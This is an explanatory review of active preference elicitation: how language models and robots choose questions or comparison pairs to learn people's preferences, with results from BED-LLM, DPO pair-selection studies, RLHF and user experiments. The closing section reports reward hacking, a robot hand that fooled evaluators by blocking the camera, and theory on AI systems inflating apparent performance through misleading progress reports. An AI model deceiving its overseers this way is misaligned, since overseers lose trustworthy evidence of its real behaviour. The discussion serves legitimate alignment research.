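Usually nobody can list all the hypotheses in advance. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did without a list by having the language model propose the hypotheses too. They tested their system on Twenty Questions, where the questioner has to find an animal, a celebrity or a thing and knows only which of these categories it belongs to. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model proposes about 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far, under instructions to make them varied.
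2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how probable each earlier answer would have been. The program discards the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 20%, and gives all the survivors equal weight.
3. The model writes 15 candidate questions.
4. For every candidate and every surviving hypothesis, the program reads off the model's probability of each answer, then computes the information gain.
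5. The program asks the question with the highest gain. If only one hypothesis is left, it asks whether that is the answer.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation in the fourth step with the example of a man born in the 20th century. The numbers in the example are made up.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy once the person is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
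| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal has the same flaw as the earlier one about green and blue plates. Its answer is hard to predict but would give little information about who the man is.

The check in the second step is necessary because language models don't reliably take earlier answers into account. Even when its prompt said that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in a list of 15 names. BED-LLM requests the hypotheses in a batch because the model kept returning the same few famous people when it was sampled 200 separate times, one name at a time.

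This is cruder than a Bayesian update. Suppose one hypothesis gave each of four answers a probability of 95%, and another gave each of them 25%. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, Bayes' theorem would make the first about 200 times as likely as the second, but BED-LLM keeps both and gives them the same weight.

The table below shows how often each method had found the target by the end of the game, averaged over six language models with 100 targets per category. Separate copies of the same model asked and answered the questions.

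| How the system chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Prompt to reason before asking | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| The model picks one of the 15 candidates by reasoning | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Information gain (BED-LLM) | 86% | 74% | 52% |
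| Information gain without discarding hypotheses | 33% | 29% | 18% |

Choosing questions by information gain instead of entropy added between 9 and 20 percentage points when hypotheses and candidate questions were produced in the same way. It took no extra calls to the model, because both scores use the same probabilities. The check on hypotheses mattered even more, since without it the calculation did about as badly as a plain prompt or worse.

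The two formulas for information gain are equivalent in theory, but a language model's probabilities are too inconsistent for them to agree in practice. When Choudhury and colleagues used the definition directly and had the model estimate how likely each hypothesis would be after each possible answer, the average success rate across the three categories was 42%, compared with 71% for BED-LLM. They argue that a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" measure uncertainty better than its probabilities for thousands of possible names. The direct method was also slower, taking 41 hours to play 100 games about animals with one model, compared with 2.5 hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for the plain prompt.

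Another choice was to predict each answer from the hypothesis alone, without showing the model the conversation so far. Including the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 tests.

Twenty yes-no answers can in principle distinguish about a million possibilities, so the failures probably don't come from a shortage of questions. The model can't identify a target it never proposes, however good the questions are. When Choudhury and colleagues allowed one model 50 questions, the other methods caught up somewhat, but BED-LLM stayed ahead.

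### Inferring tastes in film

Because tastes are vaguer than the mostly factual answers in Twenty Questions, Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether their method could learn what films someone likes. They used the ratings of 200 real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A language model turned each user's ratings into a paragraph about their tastes, and another model answered questions as the person described in the paragraph.

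The hypotheses were also paragraphs of this kind. BED-LLM asked five questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". With five possible answers, a question can yield up to 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-no question. The system then recommended ten films, and the answering model rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the paragraph.

BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting, though plain prompting came closer to it here than in Twenty Questions. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer was no better than plain prompting. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the answerer were different models. This is encouraging because a real person will also answer differently from how the questioner's model predicts.

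A language model rated how well the films fit a paragraph, so the ratings don't show whether the MovieLens users would have enjoyed them. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their approach with OPEN, a system by Handa and colleagues in which the language model only names the relevant features and a Bradley-Terry model supplies the probabilities. That makes the uncertainty easier to calculate, but it only works if a weighted sum of features can describe the preferences.

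### Whether reasoning or training improves the questions

The calculation would be unnecessary if a language model could find the best question by reasoning. In the Twenty Questions tests, prompting the models to reason before asking a question raised their average success rate from 30% to 40%, still far below BED-LLM's 71%. GPT-4o gained 15 to 18 percentage points in each category, while Llama-3.3-70B gained at most 3. All six models date from 2024, and none had the long training in reasoning that is now common, so these results can't show whether stronger models need the calculation less.

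Training can also teach the model to ask good questions, which saves computation during the conversation, but the designer has to decide what to reward. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) compared a reward based on the reduction in entropy with a simpler one based on counting. The model trained on the counting reward finished in fewer turns, but it gained much less information and produced worse final output. It had learned to ask broad questions that had little effect, instead of asking about the most uncertain attributes first.

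*RPS* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to select prompts that draw out information a user hasn't volunteered. The reward measures how much closer the model's estimate gets to the true information, scaled so that progress still counts when little is left to learn. Computing this reward requires the true information during training, so the users must be simulated or must have stated their preferences beforehand.

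Models may also differ in what information they seek. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studied how such differences shape a series of questions, using a simulation in which no questions or answers were written. An assistant learning a person's preferences could miss a topic that its model tends to neglect, even if every question it asks is informative.

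### Selecting comparisons for training

Developers also use comparisons to train language models to give better responses. Each label marks which of two responses to a prompt is better, and developers have to decide which pairs are worth labeling. Their aim differs from that of BED-LLM because they want pairs that improve the trained model, even if those pairs reveal little about whoever supplies the labels.

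Both of the main studies use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on labeled pairs without building a separate reward function first. DPO treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes response *y* to the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for a fixed copy of the model from before this training, and β sets the scale. A response that has become more likely during training has a positive *implicit reward*. DPO puts the implicit rewards of the two responses into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model so that the formula predicts the labels better.

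*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the online version, in which the model keeps writing new responses as it learns and a judge compares them. The judges were reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The paper compared random selection of pairs with active selection, which first picked the prompts for which the model's responses had the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

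The second step selects pairs with large differences in implicit reward rather than close calls. If the difference is 3, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the label with 95% confidence. When the judge agrees with that prediction, DPO changes the model very little, because its update on a pair is proportional to the probability the formula gave to the other label. The pair changes the model a lot only if the model was confidently wrong. At the start of training, the model and its fixed copy are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the differences contain no information.

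Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of its starting version. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and active selection in 10. Random selection won all six comparisons that used a judge from the GPT-5 family, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In one of these, GPT-5 preferred the model trained with active selection to its starting version only 49% of the time, so by this measure training had not improved it.

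The cases that favor active selection are hard to interpret. One of the largest gains came on the harmlessness task, with a small model (Gemma-2B) and a safety judge called Beaver. The win rate was 76% with active selection and 55% with random selection, but each figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

The win rate can also mislead. In an example with the same model and judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to nothing. All 16 responses that Oh and colleagues sampled at step 500 were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. They therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it nearly unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that active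 selection may stabilize fragile training, but this result wasn't consistent either. With a different model and task, and one of the same two judges, active selection lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, while random selection raised it by 1.

Each cycle of selecting, labeling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Whether the extra time matters depends on the price of a label. If an hour on the processor costs £3, the extra time costs about 14p per cycle, much less than the wages of people who read and compare long responses. Labels from a language model are cheap enough that it could be better to buy more of them than to pay for active selection.

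### Pairs with a large difference in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more favorable result. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each responded to every prompt. A separate reward model predicted the quality of each response, with a margin of uncertainty, and a selection rule used these predictions to choose two responses per prompt. Another language model scored both from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response was labeled as preferred. The reward model learned from the new labels before the next batch.

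Melikidze and colleagues introduced two rules for selecting pairs in which one response is much better than the other. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a plausible score at random for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the one with the lowest. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair whose scores could plausibly differ the most. They compared these with rules that select uncertain pairs or pairs of good responses, and with several simpler rules. They used each resulting set of about 60,000 pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

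| Rule for choosing a pair | Average difference in the judge's scores | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that may be the best (DTS) | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
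| Best and worst after scoring all 30 (MaxMin) | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the benchmark average was 0.506 before training. DRTS and DeltaUCB nearly tripled the gain from random selection. They outperformed random selection with 60,000 pairs using only 5,000 to 10,000, which is the basis for the claim of one sixth of the labels. The reduction was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the full set without active selection.

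Choosing the comparisons with the most uncertain preferences, the rule most similar to maximizing information gain, did worse than random selection on the benchmarks. Its slight lead in training a reward model was not significant by Melikidze and colleagues' standard. A judge's choice between an excellent response and a terrible one is predictable, so it reveals almost nothing about the judge. The pair can still be a good training example, because it clearly contrasts what the model should do with what it should avoid. DeltaQwen takes this idea furthest by labeling the larger model's response as better without asking a judge, and it had the highest benchmark gain. But the same pairs were poor training data for a reward model, which has to score many kinds of responses.

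More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.05. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the active rules on the benchmarks they used for the final scores, while random selection had no such settings to tune. When they repeated their two rules with five random seeds, the benchmark gains were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the result for random selection. The reward model's gains dropped to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as for random selection, although these runs may have used settings chosen for the benchmarks. The evidence for a benefit is therefore much stronger for training with DPO than for training reward models.

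The method reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of responses. For 60,000 prompts, the 30 models have to write 1.8 million responses, and the system uses only 120,000 of them.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained model | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Source of responses | The model in training | 30 other models |
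| What the system selects | Prompts, then pairs | One pair for every prompt |
| How it predicts quality | Implicit rewards | A separate reward model |
| Baseline | Random pairs | Random pairs and several other rules |
| Main measures | Win rate over the starting version, benchmark accuracy | Benchmark scores, accuracy of a reward model |
| Result for active selection | No consistent gain | A clear gain for rules that seek large differences |

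The variety of the responses is a more likely reason than the size of the trained models, which was nearly the same at 7 and 8 billion parameters. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the benchmark gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it was 0.090. If all the responses are similar in quality, no rule can find a pair with a large difference. Oh and colleagues' responses all came from a single model, so their pool was probably even more uniform. They suggest that random pairs from such a pool are already good training material.

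This explanation is incomplete because Melikidze and colleagues didn't run random selection on the restricted pools. Random pairs might have done as badly as DRTS there, or better.

Both studies' rules select pairs of responses with large differences in predicted quality, so the accuracy of these predictions may matter as well. Melikidze and colleagues based theirs on a strong reward model that had already learned from many comparisons. Oh and colleagues used implicit rewards, which start at zero and may be poor predictors for some time. They don't report how different the judge found the selected responses, so it is unclear whether their rule selected pairs that differed greatly in quality.

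The studies also chose prompts differently. Melikidze and colleagues kept every prompt, but Oh and colleagues' active selection concentrated on those with high-entropy responses. Their measure of entropy also tends to be higher for long responses, because each additional word makes the exact text less probable. The selected prompts may therefore have covered the task less evenly than randomly chosen ones would have.

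The size of the advantage also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their comparison with two alternatives to DPO, and DRTS's lead over random selection shrank from 0.081 to 0.035 with IPO and to 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead is about the same size as the variation between SimPO runs. The training method can't explain the disagreement, since Oh and colleagues also used DPO, but it limits how far the favorable result applies.

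To separate these explanations, someone would have to test both sets of rules on both pools of responses, with the same judge and measures. Neither study settles whether active selection generally beats random selection. Melikidze and colleagues show that a rule suited to DPO can beat random selection when the responses vary widely, and Oh and colleagues show that a different rule often fails to do so when a model learns from its own responses.

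### Ranking a fixed set of items

Active selection is easier when the goal is only to learn how much someone values each item on a list. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared eight strategies on 100 items with randomly drawn values. A formula generated the answers, with more errors and ties between items of similar value, so no people or language models took part. They scored each strategy by the correlation between its estimated values and the true ones.

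Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, resembles a chess tournament in which players meet opponents of similar strength. After each round, it updates every item's rating and then pairs items to maximize

$$P(A \text{ over } B)\,\bigl(1 - P(A \text{ over } B)\bigr)$$

Despite the name, this score ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling, not information gain.

Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better, a reduction of about 86%. The exact reduction is uncertain because Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos elsewhere put Swiss InfoGain's comparisons at around 550. Besides choosing pairs differently, the two methods estimate values differently. Swiss InfoGain uses chess-style ratings, while the baseline fits a Bradley-Terry model in only 20 small steps, which may be too few when there is little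 data.

Random selection kept one practical advantage, which is that a researcher can prepare all the pairs in advance. In a tournament, each round's pairs depend on the results of the round before. The wait between rounds is negligible when a formula does the rating, but human raters would have to wait for each other.

### What a model respondent leaves out

In Choudhury and colleagues' tests, the answering model is given either the target or a description of someone's tastes, and then receives each question separately. Its answers therefore can't be affected by fatigue, a change of mind partway through or earlier questions. This guarantees that several of the learning loop's assumptions hold, so the results can't show what happens when a person violates them.

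Misunderstandings are also less likely when a model answers. If a system asks whether the user wants a "light" phone case, two copies of the same model will probably agree on whether this means weight or color, but a person may read it the other way. Using a different model to answer only partly tests for this problem, since language models learn from much of the same text. The model playing the shopper can also check any detail against the description of the wanted product, while a real shopper may not know which version of HDMI their television needs, or may not have a particular cable in mind.

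Careless answers could do more damage when a person is answering than these tests suggest. BED-LLM permanently discards any hypothesis that makes even one answer too improbable. Someone who gets 5% of clear-cut questions wrong has only a 36% chance of answering 20 of them without a mistake, and if they do make one, the system will usually discard the true hypothesis.

Language models that label pairs of responses are also unusually consistent. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scores each response separately, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It also runs with deliberate randomness turned off, so repeating a question would mostly produce the same answer, including any mistake. An active method that does well with such a judge hasn't been tested on the momentary slips and contradictions of a human rater.

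The judge's preferences may also differ from people's. It agreed with human raters on 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval, where random guessing would give 50%. People disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%. If the disagreements were independent errors, each label would provide only about 0.05 bits of information about the human choice. Choosing pairs more carefully can reduce the number of labels needed to learn the judge's preferences, but it can't correct consistent differences between the judge and people.

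## Experiments in which people answer the chosen questions

When a real person answers, nobody knows their true preferences, so researchers need another way to check whether the system has learned them. Some give participants a goal and check whether the system recovers it. Others let participants follow their own tastes, then either ask them to judge the resulting behavior or test whether the system can predict their later choices.

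### Robots and games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people could train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs just by comparing clips of their behavior. The overseer watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal, or said the two couldn't be compared. One neural network learned a reward function from these answers. A second network learned behavior that this function scored highly, and the next clips came from that new behavior. The response model was Bradley-Terry plus a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the right answer is.

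Most of the overseers were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. On eight simulated robot tasks, robots trained on about 700 answers nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, and the results varied more. On most of the games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the same number of error-free simulated answers, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

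The experiments measured success by the task's official reward function, so they tested whether people could convey a goal that the researchers had chosen. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, which makes small differences between tasks hard to interpret. Among the larger differences, a robot called Ant did better with human answers than with simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, human answers led to better scores than training on the score itself, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In both cases, the agent did better on the official reward because people's answers departed from it.

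Some behaviors had no official reward to compare with. To teach one of them, the researchers themselves answered 900 questions in less than an hour, and a simulated one-legged robot learned to do one backflip after another. They offer a video of the robot as evidence.

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips by disagreement within an ensemble, usually of three networks. They compared this with random selection using only simulated answers, and in some tasks choosing by disagreement made performance worse. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation written to explain these mixed results, concludes that whether active selection beats random selection depends heavily on the environment and the task. The experiments with contractors don't show which is better, because no contractor answered randomly chosen questions.

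The timing of the questions made a clearer difference. In another test with simulated answers, the system asked all its questions at the start of training, so the reward function was trained only on early, clumsy behavior. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which made its rallies very long.

### Easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, compared two selection rules using people's answers. Fifteen people trained a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve trained a real Fetch robot to reach past obstacles. For each task, they answered 30 comparison questions, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal. The questions came in random order, and participants didn't know which rule had chosen each one.

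After each comparison, participants rated how easy it was to choose and reported whether they could tell the options apart. In all three tasks, they found the questions chosen by information gain easier. With the car and the tossing robot, they were also significantly less likely to report that they couldn't tell the options apart.

For those two tasks, Bıyık and colleagues computed the best behavior under each learned reward function and showed both behaviors to participants, who significantly preferred the one based on information gain. This is a more demanding test than recovering an assigned goal because the preferences were the participants' own. However, all participants had first ranked the relevant features to be more consistent.

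The study's weakness is that it compared its method only with volume removal, which can favor questions with identical options, so people predictably struggled with those questions. Nobody answered random questions, which had caused simulated users only slightly more mistakes than the study's method, so the method's questions may be only slightly easier to answer than random ones.

### Telling people what to look at

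An overseer who watches a robot carry coffee past a laptop and a colleague may forget to watch the laptop. Merker and colleagues allow for this by adding a term for attention to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l\,(\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))}}$$

Here $w_l$ is the weight of feature *l* in the overseer's preferences, $\phi_l(A)$ is the amount of that feature in option *A*, and $\beta_l$ is the attention the overseer gives the feature. If $\beta_l$ is zero, the overseer ignores the feature when choosing.

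Suppose motion A stays 2 units further from the colleague than motion B but goes 3 units closer to the laptop, and the overseer gives both distances a weight of 1. An overseer who attends to both distances picks A 27% of the time, while one who attends only to the colleague picks it 88% of the time. If the robot assumes full attention, it will learn from repeated choices of A that the laptop hardly matters.

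Merker and colleagues direct the person's attention instead of measuring it. The robot uses demonstrations to identify which features the person handled poorly, discards what it had inferred about those features, and tells the person to focus on them. When it processes the answers, it sets $\beta_l$ to zero for every other feature.

Twelve people took part in a test with a simulated robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers showed them three good motions and told them that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from the laptop and the human. Each participant worked under four conditions, with and without the corrected starting point and with and without the instruction to focus. Each condition had two tasks of ten comparisons, so everyone answered 80 comparisons. To measure success, the researchers used their own reward function to score the motions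 that the robot ranked highest after ten answers.

The corrected starting point and the instruction each improved this score significantly, and each helped more when the other was present. Participants also found the questions easier and the work less demanding with the instruction. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One participant liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the features without help.

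The participants were assigned a goal, so these results show that such help lets people convey a goal more efficiently, but not whether the robot would learn what they themselves want. The robot also had the correct list of neglected features, which in practice it would have to infer. Ten questions may also be about the right number for the method. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the instruction peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about only the distance to the laptop can't show how much of that distance the overseer would give up for other things.

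### Yes-no questions written by a language model

Li and colleagues tested yes-no questions on topics where people's own opinions counted. In their method, *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), a language model, here GPT-4, questions someone and then predicts their judgments. Each of the 388 participants used one method to describe what they liked to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

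| Method | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asks yes-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-4 asks open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| GPT-4 makes up examples to judge | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Participant writes a paragraph | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Participant judges random real articles | 30 | – | – |
| Participant judges a varied set of real articles | 31 | – | – |

Each participant had up to five minutes, with no limit on the number of questions. Participants then judged 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 possible email addresses. GPT-4 used what they had written earlier to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each item. A prediction of 80% scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The main measure was how much these scores improved on those GPT-4 got without any information about the participant. This improvement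 was averaged over the five minutes so that faster methods scored higher.

For articles and stealing bread, all three kinds of GPT-4 question led to significantly better predictions than no information. For email addresses, only the made-up examples did. Open questions did better than the paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and about as well for stealing bread. For articles, open questions also did better than both ways of judging real examples. In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues report that yes-no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic, though the study was too small to establish the difference for stealing bread.

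It is less clear whether yes-no questions are worse than open ones, because Li and colleagues compared each kind of GPT-4 question with the older methods, not with the other kinds. Participants in the yes-no condition could also type whatever they liked. When GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters such as "+" or "\_", one participant accepted subdomains and the underscore but rejected the plus sign. A plain yes or no would have lost most of that answer, so the results probably overstate how well yes-no questions would work if people could only answer yes or no.

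A bare yes or no can also mislead. One participant answered no when GPT-4 asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise, though the participant may have meant that a period is optional, in which case both answers were right. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept the address, while the newer GPT-4o, given the same conversation, predicted that the participant would reject it.

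Written descriptions had problems too. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. People who wrote a paragraph about their reading tastes first rated how well it covered them at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Among people who wrote about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Questions can bring up considerations that people would leave out of their descriptions. Participants also generally found yes-no questions less demanding than writing.

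Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing invented characters, which tests whether language models can stand in for people. The methods that worked better with these characters generally worked better with people too when the questions were about articles or email addresses, but not when they were about stealing bread. Simulated respondents may therefore be least reliable on moral questions.

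GPT-4's questions didn't seem to change what people thought. Participants who had answered them gave about the same proportion of yes answers to each test item as those who had written a paragraph. This supports the assumption that asking doesn't alter the answer, but only for the group as a whole, because the proportions would also have stayed the same if the questions had pushed some people towards yes and equally many towards no.

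### Calculating which comparison to ask

In GATE, GPT-4 chose its own questions without calculating how informative they were. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added this calculation in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. Each option in a comparison has two of these features, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. OPEN picks the pair with the highest information gain under a Bradley-Terry model, and GPT-4 turns it into a question in plain English with an example of each kind of article.

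In all, 255 people took part, with 39 to 48 in each of six conditions. They answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices, each between two real *New York Times* articles. Success meant predicting these choices more accurately than before the first question, with early improvement counting for more.

When the Bradley-Terry model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons led to more accurate predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without the calculation. The Bradley-Terry model also predicted people's choices from answers to OPEN's questions better than GPT-4 did. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked much better than comparisons, but OPEN's comparisons combined with the Bradley-Terry model worked better still. A question format that seems uninformative may therefore only be poorly suited to the method used to interpret the answers. This possibility applies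 to GATE too, where a language model made all the predictions.

The wording of the questions matters. In one condition, participants saw OPEN's chosen comparisons as raw lists of ones and zeros, with a key to the features, and had to work out what each option meant. The predictions became significantly less accurate, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The calculation that chooses the questions assumes that the overseer understands them, so it does not adjust when the overseer is confused.

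Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned, which suggests that people are better at choosing between articles than at explaining how they choose.

Among these studies, OPEN provides the best evidence that calculating information gain helps with real respondents, though it covers only news articles and compares the method with questions written by GPT-4. Neither Handa and colleagues nor Merker and colleagues had people answer randomly chosen questions. Li and colleagues had one group judge random articles, but the group closest to active selection judged articles from 15 clusters in turn, regardless of their earlier answers. These experiments therefore barely test whether active selection beats random selection with people.

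### What a yes-no answer leaves out

To find out why someone prefers an option, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison: which feature was most responsible for the preference? They assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in value, with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|}}$$

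where $\theta_f$ is the weight of feature *f*, $\Phi_f$ is its total over the whole motion, and β is how reliably the person identifies it. With seven features to choose from, the second answer can carry up to 2.8 bits, on top of the one bit from the comparison.

Ten students with at least a year of driving experience taught a simulated car how to drive. They answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the additional question, which they could skip if they weren't sure. Basu and colleagues then showed them how the car would drive in ten new situations under each of the two learned reward functions. The students chose the reward function learned with the additional question 74% of the time and rated it higher for safety and efficiency.

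The two methods used the same number of comparisons, but the richer one could collect twice as many answers, so the study doesn't show that asking for a reason is a better use of someone's time than asking for another comparison. An earlier pilot with a few users suggests that asking about features also makes the comparisons themselves more reliable. In a Bradley-Terry model whose value differences are multiplied by a reliability β, the best-fitting β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for those accompanied by a question about features. For two options that differ in value by 0.5, these correspond to choosing the better one 69% and 94% of the time.

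Thinking about reasons may have helped people compare the options. But the system also selected different pairs when it was going to ask for a reason. These pairs tended to differ in only a few features, which may have made them easier to compare. The method requires features that people can understand, such as "distance to other cars", and a feature inside a neural network may have no name.

A fair comparison of formats has to count time as well as answers. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for the task of learning which words have positive or negative associations. They simulated the answers from existing ratings by many people, but estimated the time per answer from an experiment in which people did the task. They then multiplied the time per answer by the number of answers needed to reach 75% accuracy to get the total time.

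| Question | Possible answers | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word positive or negative? | 2 | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Which of these four words is the most positive (or most negative), and is it positive or negative? | 8 | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank these four words and mark where the positive ones end | 120 | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

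Ranking needs 85% fewer answers than yes-no labels but reduces the total time by only 42%. Picking one word of four is slightly faster overall than ranking, even though it needs more than twice as many answers. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also let the system choose the format with the most expected information per second, which cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with yes-no labels alone.

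In this task, restricting people to two answers roughly doubles the time they need. That estimate assumes that people rank four words as accurately as the simulation does, and that they don't slow down or become careless over most of an hour. The task also uses words with widely shared associations, and the result could be different for one person's preferences about a robot or an assistant.

Richer feedback can also be physically tiring. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of twelve other people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

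### When the overseer misperceives the behavior

An overseer who understands the question and answers honestly can still give the wrong answer because they are mistaken about what happened. OpenAI described an example in a 2017 blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

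This is likely to be a persistent error, and a second person who sees the clip from the same angle will probably make it too. Merker and colleagues model inattention, but these evaluators were paying attention to the grasp and the image misled them.

The mistake can be written as part of the response model. Suppose the overseer sees an image *o* and has to infer the actual outcome *s*. They then judge the behavior by the value they expect it to have,

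$$\tilde r(o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, r(s)$$

where $P(s \mid o)$ is what the overseer believes after seeing the image. Say that a real grasp is worth 10 and a miss is worth nothing, and that when the hand covers the ball, the overseer is 90% sure it is holding it. The image is then worth 9 to the overseer, whether the grasp is real or not.

Training makes the problem worse. If an honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time and the overseer can plainly see when it fails, it appears to be worth 6.3 on average, while its true value is 7. Covering the ball always appears to be worth 9 but is worth nothing. A system that maximizes apparent value will therefore learn to cover the ball, even without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever gets approval.

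Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They consider overseers who see only part of what happens and judge it by what they believe happened. Suppose a system learns to maximize this apparent value and ends up behaving worse than the best available behavior. They prove that, under certain conditions, the system must make the overseer overestimate its performance more than the best behavior would, sacrifice real performance so that the overseer underestimates it less, or do both. The robot hand is an example of the first, and a software agent that wastes time producing reassuring progress reports would be an example of the second.

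Asking more informative questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. If the system assumes that the overseer sees everything, a few answers will make it assign a high probability to covering the ball being good. Asking again would then provide almost no information, so active selection chooses questions about something else.

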